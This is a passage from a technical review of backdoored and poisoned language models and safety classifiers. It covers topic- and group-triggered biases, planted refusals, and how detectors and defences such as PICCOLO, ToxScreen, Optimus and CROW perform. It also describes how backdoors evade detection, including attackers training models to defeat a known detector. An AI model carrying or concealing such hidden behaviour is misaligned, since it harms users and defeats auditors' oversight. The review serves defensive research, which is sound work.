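Mentions of women and Central Americans were also flagged more often. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. A region needed only 50 sentences to be included in the analysis, so a few similar web pages may explain part of the gap. One system, a list of racist and misogynist slurs, instead flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people (3.5% compared with 5.7%), because it contained no slurs against transgender people.

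Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guards flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The figures suggest that much of the flagged text was harmless, but they are too uncertain to serve as error rates.

A simple calculation shows how the two stages add up. Suppose that 2% of web texts mention a certain group, and that a filter removes 40% of these and 10% of all others. The group's share of the remaining text is

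(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 1.3%

Suppose also that the chatbot mentions the group in 1.3% of its replies, and that a guard blocks 30% of those and 5% of the rest. The group then appears in about 1.0% of the replies users see, half its original share. These figures are invented, and a real chatbot does not reproduce its training data so exactly, but neither stage corrects the other's errors. If a filter instead misses abuse of one group, that abuse stays in the training data and the chatbot may learn from it.

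How far a backdoor spreads in this way depends on its trigger. A secret phrase appears on hardly any web pages, so a filter with a backdoor like BadFair's would treat almost all text normally, and the backdoor would let through only the few abusive texts that someone had marked with the phrase. A backdoor triggered by a subject would affect far more text. If a developer cleaned a chatbot's training data with the guard that flagged 98% of harmless law questions, very little text about law could remain, and the chatbot's poor answers about law would look like the result of an ordinary gap in its training.

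Combining several classifiers does not necessarily solve the problem. The Qwen team labelled some of its guard's training data by a vote among models, but voting cancels out only the errors that models make independently, not those they share. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between systems with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other and about 0.50 with the list of sexual vocabulary, which ignores context. Some of this agreement may come from correct verdicts, but the human annotators' answers suggest that the systems also share many mistakes.

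Labels also shape a chatbot more directly when they serve as rewards. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists reinforcement learning among the uses of judge models. If the judge gives low scores to harmless answers about one group, training will make the chatbot less likely to give them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a backdoored reward model can pass its trigger's effect on to a chatbot trained with it. The chatbot keeps the behaviour even if the developer later replaces the reward model.

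Developers who inherit biased labels will find them hard to trace. A filtered dataset contains only the texts that the filter kept, so a developer who inspects it cannot tell whether a subject is rare on the web or the filter removed it. To find out, the developer would need the unfiltered text, or at least a record of what each classifier rejected.

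## Finding a backdoor in a finished model

An organisation that downloads a model or an adapter rarely gets the training data with it, so it has to look for a backdoor in the finished product. It may want to know whether the model has a backdoor, what the trigger is, or whether an incoming request contains the trigger. A method for finding out one of these things may not help with the others.

Researchers have tried four main approaches to finding a backdoor in a finished model. One of them, testing candidate triggers, requires only running prompts through the model, while the other three usually require access to its weights.

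| Approach | What the defender needs | What the method computes | What counts as a find | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | Weights and, for classifiers, a few clean texts | A fragment of text that produces the same behaviour on many inputs | A fragment that works abnormally well | Triggers that work only for one group or have no fixed wording |
| Inspecting activations | Weights, plus either examples of triggered prompts or a clean model | Differences in internal activity between prompts or between models | Unusual activity on certain prompts | Planted behaviour that resembles normal behaviour |
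| Inspecting weights or adapters | Weights, plus other models for comparison | How fine-tuning changed the weights | A change unlike those in clean models | Large models, and attackers who know the test |
| Testing candidate triggers | A list of candidates and a behaviour to look for | How often each candidate produces that behaviour | A candidate that stands out from the rest | Triggers that are not on the list |

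### Reconstructing a classifier's trigger

To check a classifier for a backdoor, a reconstruction tool takes some clean texts from one class and searches for a short string that makes the classifier put all of them in another class. No short string should do this reliably in a clean model, so the tool reports a backdoor if it finds such a string.

Xue and colleagues tried two such tools, PICCOLO and DBS, on RoBERTa toxicity classifiers. They gave the tools 20 clean texts per class and used 50 backdoored and 50 clean models for each type of backdoor.

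| Backdoor | Tool | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words, all groups | PICCOLO | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 97% |
| Inserted words, all groups | DBS | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 99% |
| Sentence structure, all groups | PICCOLO | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 94% |
| Sentence structure, all groups | DBS | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 96% |
| BadFair, one group | PICCOLO | 6 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 54% |
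| BadFair, one group | DBS | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 58% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate. PICCOLO caught only 12% of the BadFair classifiers and DBS caught 18%, so the tools' accuracy on BadFair comes almost entirely from the clean models they correctly identified as clean.

Xue and colleagues explain that BadFair's trigger works mainly on texts about the target group, and the tools do not know which group that is. Suppose that a tenth of the sample texts concern the target group. Even if the search tries the exact trigger, the success rates for RoBERTa imply that it produces the false label in only about

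0.1 × 91.1% + 0.9 × 21.8% ≈ 29%

of cases. The trigger of an ordinary backdoor would do so in about 98%. A search for strings that work on nearly everything will therefore discard the true one. The tools also assume that a simple boundary inside the model separates triggered texts from the rest, and this assumption breaks down when the label depends on the trigger and the group together.

The team then changed PICCOLO to search for a trigger separately within each group. This version correctly classified 70% of a set of 20 models, half of which were backdoored. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The defender also has to list the groups an attacker might have chosen, and each additional group makes the search take longer.

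Even for ordinary backdoors, accuracy on an equal mix of clean and backdoored models makes the tools look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a company screens 1,000 downloaded classifiers, five of which have a backdoor triggered by inserted words. At the rates in the table, PICCOLO would probably catch all five, but it would also flag about 40 clean models, and someone would have to investigate each one.

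### Reconstructing a chatbot's trigger

A chatbot has no short list of labels from which to work backwards to a trigger, and its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in which methods that adjusted a string step by step achieved a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as picking sentences at random.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) narrowed the search for a trigger by using the fact that backdoored chatbots memorise their poisoned examples especially well. When the team gave such a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, it often wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

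Their scanner needs the model's files, but no clean model and no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. It first generates 510 outputs under different settings and extracts the strings that recur. It then puts fragments of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which shows in its attention weights (the numbers that determine how much each token influences the others).
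- The model's output becomes less varied.
- The output differs sharply from what the model writes without the fragment.

The scanner combines these signs into one score and returns a ranked list of candidates. It does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that different words and different positions in the prompt could set off the backdoors it studied.

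Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. The planted behaviour was either one fixed hostile sentence or insecure computer code. The code varied between requests, which made the task harder, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Microsoft's plain-language account, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

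These signs fit a biased chatbot poorly. Its answers are worded differently each time, so the drop in variety may be small. If the trigger is a topic, the model has to process it together with the rest of the question to answer, so the sign in the attention weights may disappear. The memorised examples could still help, because an auditor who saw the model write repeated hostile answers about the same politician would have a good lead, regardless of the scores.

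Defenders can also start their search from the suspected behaviour. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that a defender can guess what a model might do wrong, such as favouring job applicants of a certain nationality, but not when. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. Their method finds and ranks the features that would make the suspected answer more likely, and a person reads the labels of the highest-ranked ones.

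The method worked on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each of which gave a fixed reply when a certain theme came up. In a blind test, a researcher who knew only the reply correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language. The method failed on a model that had learned the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, the researchers could not find the link to peanuts. They did not test hiring bias, and they expect that a model with such a bias would reveal it less readily than the peanut model revealed its false claim.

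### Inspecting activations

Al Mamun and colleagues tested a detector that examines a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. The detector measures how strongly the neurons respond and how many exceed a threshold. A small classifier learns from examples to separate normal prompts from malicious ones, so the defender needs prompts that set off the backdoor, or similar ones.

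The team trained the detector on 400 normal and 400 malicious examples. Half of the malicious examples were questions about men answered with refusals, and the other half contained an inserted trigger phrase. They then tested the detector on a Llama-2-7B model that refused questions about the Democratic Party, and on models with ordinary backdoors.

| Planted behaviour | Score using strength of response | Score using number of active neurons |
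|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoors with inserted phrases | 100% | 98% to 99.9% |
| Refusals, 2% of data poisoned | 9% | 5% |
| Refusals, 10% of data poisoned | 13% | 8% |

Al Mamun and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but the low ones make more sense as the share of refused questions that the detector caught. Half the test questions were refused and half were ordinary, so a detector that labeled every question ordinary would have had 50% accuracy.

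Their explanation is that the detector has no information about which topic the attacker chose. Training it on refusals to questions about men did not help it recognise refusals to questions about Democrats. The normal examples may have made detection harder. Half of them came from safety training, where the right response to a harmful request is to refuse, so the detector had probably learned to treat refusals as normal. A planted refusal differs from a legitimate one mainly in the question that prompts it, and the detector had no information about which questions deserve an answer.

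Activation detectors can be very accurate when the planted behaviour is unlike anything the model normally does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Their AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random normal one, was above 99%, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger. But such a probe detects nothing until somebody sends a triggered prompt, so a buyer cannot use it to check in advance whether a model is safe.

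*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study backdoors that made models with one billion and eight billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing a feature that responds to the trigger may therefore not stop the behaviour.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

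A newer method needs no triggered examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume to be clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run other prompts through both models. Write m<sub>l</sub>(x) for the suspect's activations at layer l on prompt x, and r<sub>l</sub>(x) for the copy's. The score is

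s(x) = Σ<sub>l</sub> [1 − cos(m<sub>l</sub>(x), r<sub>l</sub>(x))]

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a high score means the models process the prompt differently. The auditor ranks 518 groups of ten prompts by their average score and reads the groups at the top.

The prompts do not have to contain the exact trigger, because related prompts also score higher. In one test model, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for a series of novels. Ordinary prompts about the novels scored 6.1 standard deviations above the normal average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7. The trigger itself scored 204, but an auditor would see such a score only by happening to include the trigger in a prompt.

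The method ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models, two of which had backdoors directly involving bias. One gave sexist answers to racist prompts. The other slanted its answers politically when users said they worked for the federal government and asked about policy. The team also tested two Chinese models for political censorship. In the table, the ranking score is 1 if the relevant groups come first, and the last two columns show how many standard deviations a result is above the normal average.

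| Suspect model | Ranking score | Ranking score, random order | Triggered prompts | Similar prompts that should not trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist answers | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Political slant | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, possible censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, possible censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

These are the most encouraging results so far for finding bias whose trigger is a subject. But some groups will rank highest even in a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues treat scores more than 1.645 standard deviations above average as unusual. If the scores are normally distributed, that would include about 26 of the 518 groups, which an auditor would have to follow up by hand. The researchers had also deliberately placed a few groups in the prompt collection near the triggers. All the models had between seven and nine billion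 parameters.

The method might not work well on planted refusals, which the team did not test. Haselhorst and colleagues note that two chatbots with separate safety training will differ on sensitive prompts even if neither has a backdoor, because they refuse different things. An auditor without a model closely related to the suspect one could mistake this difference for tampering.

The team also checked one of its own backdoored models for the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner relies on, and found only weak evidence of them. The two methods may therefore be useful for different kinds of backdoor.

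### Inspecting weights and adapters

A defender can also examine a model's weights without running it. PEFTGuard does this with a classifier trained on a large collection of adapters labelled clean or poisoned. Al Mamun and colleagues added adapters with planted refusals to its training data, then tested it on ten adapters with planted refusals on other topics. It classified all ten as clean, but flagged all the adapters that they had poisoned in more familiar ways. This fits their argument that planting refusals changes a model less than planting new behaviour does.

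Such detectors also work less well on large models. Khilar cites one whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with seven billion. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. TrojAI, a US government research programme, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

Khilar's own method aims to name the trigger rather than just classify the model. The defender needs the suspect's weights, the base model that its maker fine-tuned, and about six clean fine-tuned versions of the same base, one of which serves as the reference. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in the reference model, and let x(k) be the base model's representation of token k at that point in the network. The quantity

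σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

measures how strongly the change acts on that token. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a certain word, σ should be large for the tokens that make up the word.

Ranking tokens by σ alone does not work, because all fine-tuned versions of a base model tend to change in similar ways. For two unrelated clean versions, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) among clean models:

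z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k)

The method repeats this for several early layers and reports the token with the highest z. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, that token was part of the trigger. The vocabulary had 49,152 tokens in most of the experiments, so this is very unlikely to be chance. In a test on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers when it included the comparison with clean models and none when it left the comparison out.

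The 14 models came from only six trigger designs, and none had more than half a billion parameters. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the formula can train a model to evade the method without weakening the backdoor. The method wrongly flagged two of six clean models as backdoored before Khilar corrected for differences in how developers train their models. It also identified the trigger of a model whose backdoor no longer worked, so finding a trigger shows that someone once trained the model on it, but not that it still has any effect.

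All the planted triggers were short phrases of unusual words, and Khilar says that common words are harder to detect. A slant against a politician might show up as a high score for the politician's name, but no one has tested this. A dialect or language used as a trigger would be spread over hundreds of ordinary words, so a method that reports one token could at best give a hint of it.

Khilar reviews proofs, based on assumptions from cryptography, that an attacker can construct certain neural networks with backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. These proofs concern simpler networks and image models, and they assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. Another theoretical paper argues that if a backdoor rule is simple enough for a model to learn from poisoned data, a defender with the weights can reconstruct it. If this is right, an attacker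 who only poisons data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor than one who builds the model.

### Testing candidate triggers: ToxScreen

Most of these methods depend on information or resources a real auditor may lack. *ToxScreen*, released in July 2026, tests what a defender can do without them. The defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy and does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

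The collection contains about 800 models based on six chatbots, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B. The backdoors have four target behaviours, and their triggers include a single word, a longer phrase, different ways of referring to Joe Biden, and a youthful writing style. The table shows how often the strongest backdoor in each chatbot produced its target behaviour.

| Target behaviour | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
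|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 22% to 82% | 0% to 45% |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 15% to 100% | 0% to 14% |
| Giving very negative answers on any subject | 5% to 85% | 1% to 3% |
| Speaking negatively about one person, Elon Musk | 55% to 100% | 0% to 3% |

Some of the backdoors hardly worked, so a detector that misses them has not necessarily failed. For example, a backdoor meant to produce negative answers on any subject did so only 5% of the time in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in Llama-3.3-70B.

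In the most successful method, the researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. This takes about 3.6 million responses per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

Gradient search never found the planted trigger. It starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly changes it to make the unwanted output more likely. The strings it found made models misbehave, but they were general-purpose jailbreaks. The search rewards any string that produces the behaviour, so it does not favour the planted one, and there may be far more jailbreaks than triggers.

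False hits also affected the look-up. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In a safety classifier based on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking there means little. In another classifier, based on OLMo-3-7B, the trigger ranked 23rd. *ToxScreen* reports that look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but a working trigger can evidently rank below other strings that also work. A model that misbehaves in response to random words is still suspicious, and an auditor could reject it without knowing why it does so.

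To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect the behaviour, using a second derivative. Call this σ<sub>1</sub>. For a candidate c, they computed

ρ(c) = σ<sub>1</sub>(prompt with c) ÷ σ<sub>1</sub>(prompt without c)

Planted triggers lowered σ<sub>1</sub> much more than most jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the false hits and almost none of the real triggers. But the method's description gives a stricter limit of 0.70, so it is unclear which limit would suit a new model.

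The backdoors also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points, while average performance over four benchmarks changed by no more than about 2.5 points. The researchers suggest treating the TruthfulQA shift as a warning sign, but they measured it against a clean model with the same fine-tuning, which the defender in their own scenario does not have.

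### When the trigger is a topic, a person or a group

The researchers put the planted trigger on the look-up list themselves, an advantage no real auditor would have. They also inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out when tested, but not that anyone would think to test it.

If the trigger is a single token, the defender can test the whole vocabulary. The largest vocabulary in Khilar's experiments had 151,665 tokens, so testing each token with 150 prompts would take about 23 million responses. That is a lot of computation but possible, whereas testing every two-token phrase is impractical.

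Trigger topics are easier to search for in one way, because there are fewer of them and the defender may not need the exact one. *ToxScreen* trained Llama-3.1-8B to react to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, in up to 97% of tests. Testing this model with the name of almost any famous American politician would have exposed it. But a planted bias can be narrower. In the Virtual Prompt Injection experiments, the bias against Biden hardly affected answers about Kamala Harris, so a defender would have had to ask about Biden himself.

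*ToxScreen* warns that no search through tokens will reveal a backdoor that biases a model against one person to a defender who does not already suspect that person is the target. Testing the model on a list of names could solve part of this problem. Asking 20 questions about each of 5,000 public figures takes 100,000 responses, far fewer than the token search, and a model that gives negative answers about one of them more than half the time should be easy to spot. But the list would leave out private individuals and most small companies.

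Interpreting the results is the harder problem. If a meaningless token makes a chatbot hostile, that is good evidence of tampering, because nobody expects it to have that effect. Hostility towards a particular person is weaker evidence, because clean chatbots also criticise some people more than others. The clean model in the Virtual Prompt Injection study gave negative answers about Trump 35.5% of the time, which an auditor with no other model for comparison could have mistaken for a backdoor.

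When the trigger is the user's group, the defender can run a matched-prompt audit with each group as a candidate trigger. BadFair is harder to find because it requires a secret phrase as well as a group. With 24,000 tokens and 20 groups, the defender would have 480,000 combinations to test. Combining the groups into one test would save work but dilute the effect, as it does for PICCOLO. *ToxScreen* leaves open how to search for triggers that a few tokens cannot describe, such as a model's awareness of the situation it is in.

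Mahmoud and colleagues cite research showing that several triggers can coexist in the same model and persist through further fine-tuning. An auditor who finds and disables one backdoor therefore has to search again for others.

People who can reach a chatbot only through an online service cannot use methods that require its weights, but they can test candidates or have another language model question the chatbot at length. *ToxScreen* cites work in which some tampered models revealed the tampering when questioned in the right way. A denial would be weak evidence, because a model may be unable to describe a rule it follows.

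## Removing a backdoor and keeping poison out

A defender who controls training can keep poisoned examples out or weaken their effect. One who has only the finished model must retrain it or correct its output while it runs. Most of these methods work even if the defender doesn't know the trigger, which helps because triggers are hard to find.

### Before training: records and filters

A provenance record lists where each training example came from and who supplied it. If a developer discovers that some of a supplier's examples are slanted, the developer can use the record to find and remove the rest. The record does not show whether an example is poisoned. It also helps less against a contributor with no history of trouble, and a malicious builder can falsify it.

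Developers can also filter the examples themselves. One method uses the training loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the answer it is supposed to learn. For an answer of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) · Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(token t | the request and the earlier tokens)

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* suggested discarding the examples with the highest loss. The idea is that a model learns ordinary tasks much faster than it learns the poison, so poisoned examples should still have a high loss after the loss on most others has fallen.

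Al Mamun and colleagues tried this on 10,000 training examples, 100 of which contained planted refusals. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed almost 5,000 good examples but only 48% of the poisoned ones, about what random deletion would achieve. The remaining 5,000 examples included 52 poisoned ones, so the poisoning rate rose slightly, from 1% to 1.04%.

The team thinks the model had already learned to refuse during its safety training, so the planted refusals were easy for it. This doesn't quite fit the model they used, Llama-7B, which Meta released without safety training. But refusals also tend to open with the same few words, which any model can learn quickly. Either way, a filter that selects improbable answers will miss the planted refusals.

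Content-based filters have a similar weakness. A toxicity filter nearly eliminated the backdoor in Weeks and colleagues' experiment, where the abuse came from a single chatbot. Cheruvu and colleagues used more varied toxic conversations, collected from Reddit and from people trying to provoke chatbots, and filtering worked much less well because the examples it missed were enough to teach the behaviour. Their Llama-2 chatbot gave toxic replies to 50.8% of toxic messages without filtering and to between 28% and 38% with it, depending on the classifier, compared with 8.8% for a chatbot trained on clean data.

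### Replacing toxic examples instead of deleting them

Cheruvu and colleagues designed Optimus to work even when the classifier misses many toxic examples. Optimus keeps each flagged conversation but replaces the toxic reply with a harmless one, which the team calls "healing data". The chatbot then trains on polite replies to abuse, which counteract the toxic examples that remain.

The team compared three classifiers, one of which was a safety-trained Llama-2 model prompted to classify whether each conversation was safe to continue. They also tried two kinds of replacement: a stock sentence that fits any conversation, and a considerate reply that a language model generated for each conversation. The table shows the share of toxic replies to toxic messages after fine-tuning.

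| Classifier | Flagged examples deleted | Stock sentence as replacement | Tailored reply as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 28.2% | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 38.0% | 7.3% | 27.5% |
| Perspective API | 29.0% | 1.9% | 14.9% |

Tailored replies suited the conversations better but gave less protection. To make up for this, Optimus adds a round of direct preference optimisation, with the harmless reply as the preferred answer and the original toxic reply as the rejected one. The full method brought toxicity below the clean chatbot's level in every case except OpenAI's tool with tailored replies, where the rate fell from 27.5% to 15.4%. On a second dataset, with subtler kinds of toxicity, preference training without the replacement data left a rate of 30.9%, compared with 3.2% for the full method. The protection roughly doubled fine-tuning time, from 1.22 to 2.49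 hours on two graphics processors.

Cheruvu and colleagues studied toxicity that a chatbot learns from its training data, not secret triggers. Optimus also depends on a classifier that can detect at least some of the harm. The two commercial tools caught only 36.5% and 19.7% of replies that ignored a user's distress, and a toxicity classifier is not designed to flag a polite refusal or a one-sided account of a politician.

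The replacement step could create the kind of bias it is meant to prevent. If the classifier wrongly flagged harmless conversations in African American English, which some classifiers score as more toxic, Optimus would replace the replies with a stock sentence, and the chatbot could learn to give speakers of that dialect empty answers. This would hardly change the team's quality scores, which are averaged over 1,000 harmless conversations.

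### Defensive poisoning

A developer can also prepare for a backdoor without knowing its trigger or purpose. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (January 2026) describes a method in which the developer plants extra backdoors and then removes them, hoping that this will also remove the attacker's backdoor.

In the first stage, the developer adds four invented triggers to 4% of the training data and pairs each trigger with a string of unrelated words. The model learns these backdoors along with the attacker's. In the second stage, the developer takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and adds the invented triggers to them. Further training on these examples makes the model more likely to give the normal answer and less likely to output the unrelated words, even though the trigger is present.

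The method relies on the model handling all the triggers similarly. To check this, the researchers measured how each trigger changed the model's internal activity. On average, the changes caused by the attacker's and the developer's triggers overlapped by 25% for backdoors that produce rude replies and 37% for those that produce refusals. Changes in random directions would overlap by at most 0.1%. The developer's triggers also sometimes produced the attacker's target behaviour, although the developer had never paired them with it.

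The main tests used a severe attack that poisoned 20% of the training data. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3-8B, with ordinary fine-tuning on 128 clean examples for comparison.

| Attacker's trigger | Rude replies: no defence | Clean fine-tuning | Defensive poisoning | Refusals: no defence | Clean fine-tuning | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 48.6% | 30.7% | 0.5% | 42.2% | 16.1% | 0% |
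| Sentence structure | 87.6% | 79.8% | 0% | 88.5% | 87.2% | 1.8% |
| Inserted sentence | 82.1% | 69.3% | 0% | 85.8% | 83.0% | 0.9% |
| Style of a language model | 60.6% | 7.3% | 0% | 35.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Few defences produce such consistently low figures, but this one makes models less accurate on ordinary requests. A Qwen3-8B trained on clean data without the defence answered 90.4% of these requests correctly, while the defended models answered 76.6% to 88.9%. The paper reports that the method restores up to 98% of the clean model's performance, but that figure is from the best of the eight cases, and the worst is 85%.

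The result also depends heavily on the number of invented triggers. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, rude replies appeared in at most 0.5% of tests with four triggers, but in 38.5% to 97.2% with six. The researchers suspect that too many triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual. With a single trigger, the defence worked against three of the attacks but failed almost completely against the one based on sentence structure. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger cannot run this test, and so cannot find out whether four is the right number for their model.

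The backdoors in the main tests made the model rude or unhelpful to anyone who used the trigger. The paper reports a similar pattern with a more natural trigger, but it does not test a backdoor against a social group. A topic or dialect used as a trigger may be harder to merge with an invented trigger, because the model has already learned a lot about it from ordinary text.

### Further training on clean data

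The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor from a trained model is to fine-tune it on clean examples. Al Mamun and colleagues tested this on a Llama-2-7B model with planted refusals, which had refused about 90% of questions involving the target groups. They trained it on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes through these examples, it still refused 26% of questions about the Democratic Party, 27% of those about men, 19% of those about gamers and 20% of those about lawyers.

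Cricket stood in for whatever a new owner might want to teach the model. None of the examples were meant to show the model answering a question about Democrats or men, so the training weakened the refusals only as a side effect. Examples that directly contradict a planted behaviour should work better, as balanced examples about Joe Biden did in the Virtual Prompt Injection study, but the owner would have to know which subject the examples should cover.

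Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, compared clean fine-tuning with their own method on a wider range of backdoors. They used 100 clean examples for each. The table shows average attack success rates over five kinds of backdoor.

| Model and planted behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, slanted sentiment | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
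| Llama-2-13B, slanted sentiment | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B, slanted sentiment | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

(The paper gives 92.1% for refusals in the undefended Llama-2-7B, but its five results average 84.1%.) In all three models, clean fine-tuning left far more of the refusals than of the slanted sentiment. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study, found that some backdoors survive safety training. Min and colleagues later recreated this type of backdoor with refusals as the target behaviour. Clean fine-tuning left success rates of 20% to 53%, while CROW left rates below 1%.

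### CROW: making the model's internal states consistent

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer slightly changes the model's internal representation of it. Min and colleagues observed that these changes were smooth on ordinary inputs, but that a trigger caused abrupt jumps in a backdoored model's early and middle layers. CROW trains the model to avoid such jumps. Write h<sub>l,t</sub> for the representation of token t after layer l. The inconsistency at that point is

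1 − cos(h<sub>l,t</sub>, h<sub>l−1,t</sub>)

CROW averages this over all tokens and layers to get a single number, C, which is low when the changes are smooth.

The defender has no triggered inputs, so CROW makes a substitute. It takes a clean example and slightly alters the numbers that represent its words, in the direction that increases C. It then trains the model to minimise

ordinary training loss + α · C(altered example)

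The first term preserves the model's ability to write, and α sets how much weight consistency gets. The training takes less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

The theory behind CROW is that a trigger begins as a small disturbance and grows from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would be about 21 times as large at the end (1.1<sup>32</sup> ≈ 21). If training keeps each layer's growth factor near one, the disturbance stays small. This theory makes sense for a stray word added to a question, but less so when the trigger is the subject of the question, because the subject has to influence the model's answer.

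The best value of α is also hard to choose. After CROW was applied to Llama-2-7B with the usual α, one refusal backdoor still had a success rate of 19.6%, which a higher α brought below 3%. A real defender could not measure the success rate without the trigger, so they would not know that α was too low. Always choosing a high value could make the model less helpful. In a test on a programming model, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23 out of 10.

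Das and colleagues tested CROW against their malicious builder, who could poison far more of the data than Min and colleagues had assumed. The table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat's average negativity and its accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, after attempts to plant a negative bias in it. These attempts used the simpler of their two ways of composing the poisoned answers. The clean model had a negativity of 0.13 and an accuracy of 46%.

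| Method of attack | Negativity: no defence | After CROW | With CleanGen | MMLU: no defence | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite attack | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 44% | 40% | 46% |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 43% | 38% | 45% |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 46% | 40% | 46% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 43% | 32% | 47% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 36% | 29% | 46% |

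(For the last two methods, the accuracy figures with CleanGen are averages of the individual results, because the averages printed in the paper do not match them.)

CROW removed most of the negative bias in three of the five cases. It had no overall effect on Virtual Prompt Injection, the strongest attack, and sometimes increased the bias. CROW raised negativity from 0.44 to 0.49 when all the training data about Biden was poisoned, and from 0.45 to 0.67 in the version with longer poisoned answers. This may be because CROW works better against inserted triggers than against topics, although it did work against plain fine-tuning, which also used topics.

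General ability fell in every case, with accuracy as low as 29%, not much better than guessing. Das and colleagues suggest that the weights that carry the bias also carry useful abilities, so removing the bias damages those abilities. But they compare the treated models with a clean model that had not gone through CROW. If CROW lowers a clean model's accuracy by a similar amount, the backdoor is not the cause. Whatever the cause, an owner who used CROW on a backdoored model would lose accuracy, and an owner whose model never had a backdoor might lose it without any benefit.

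### CleanGen: checking each word against another model

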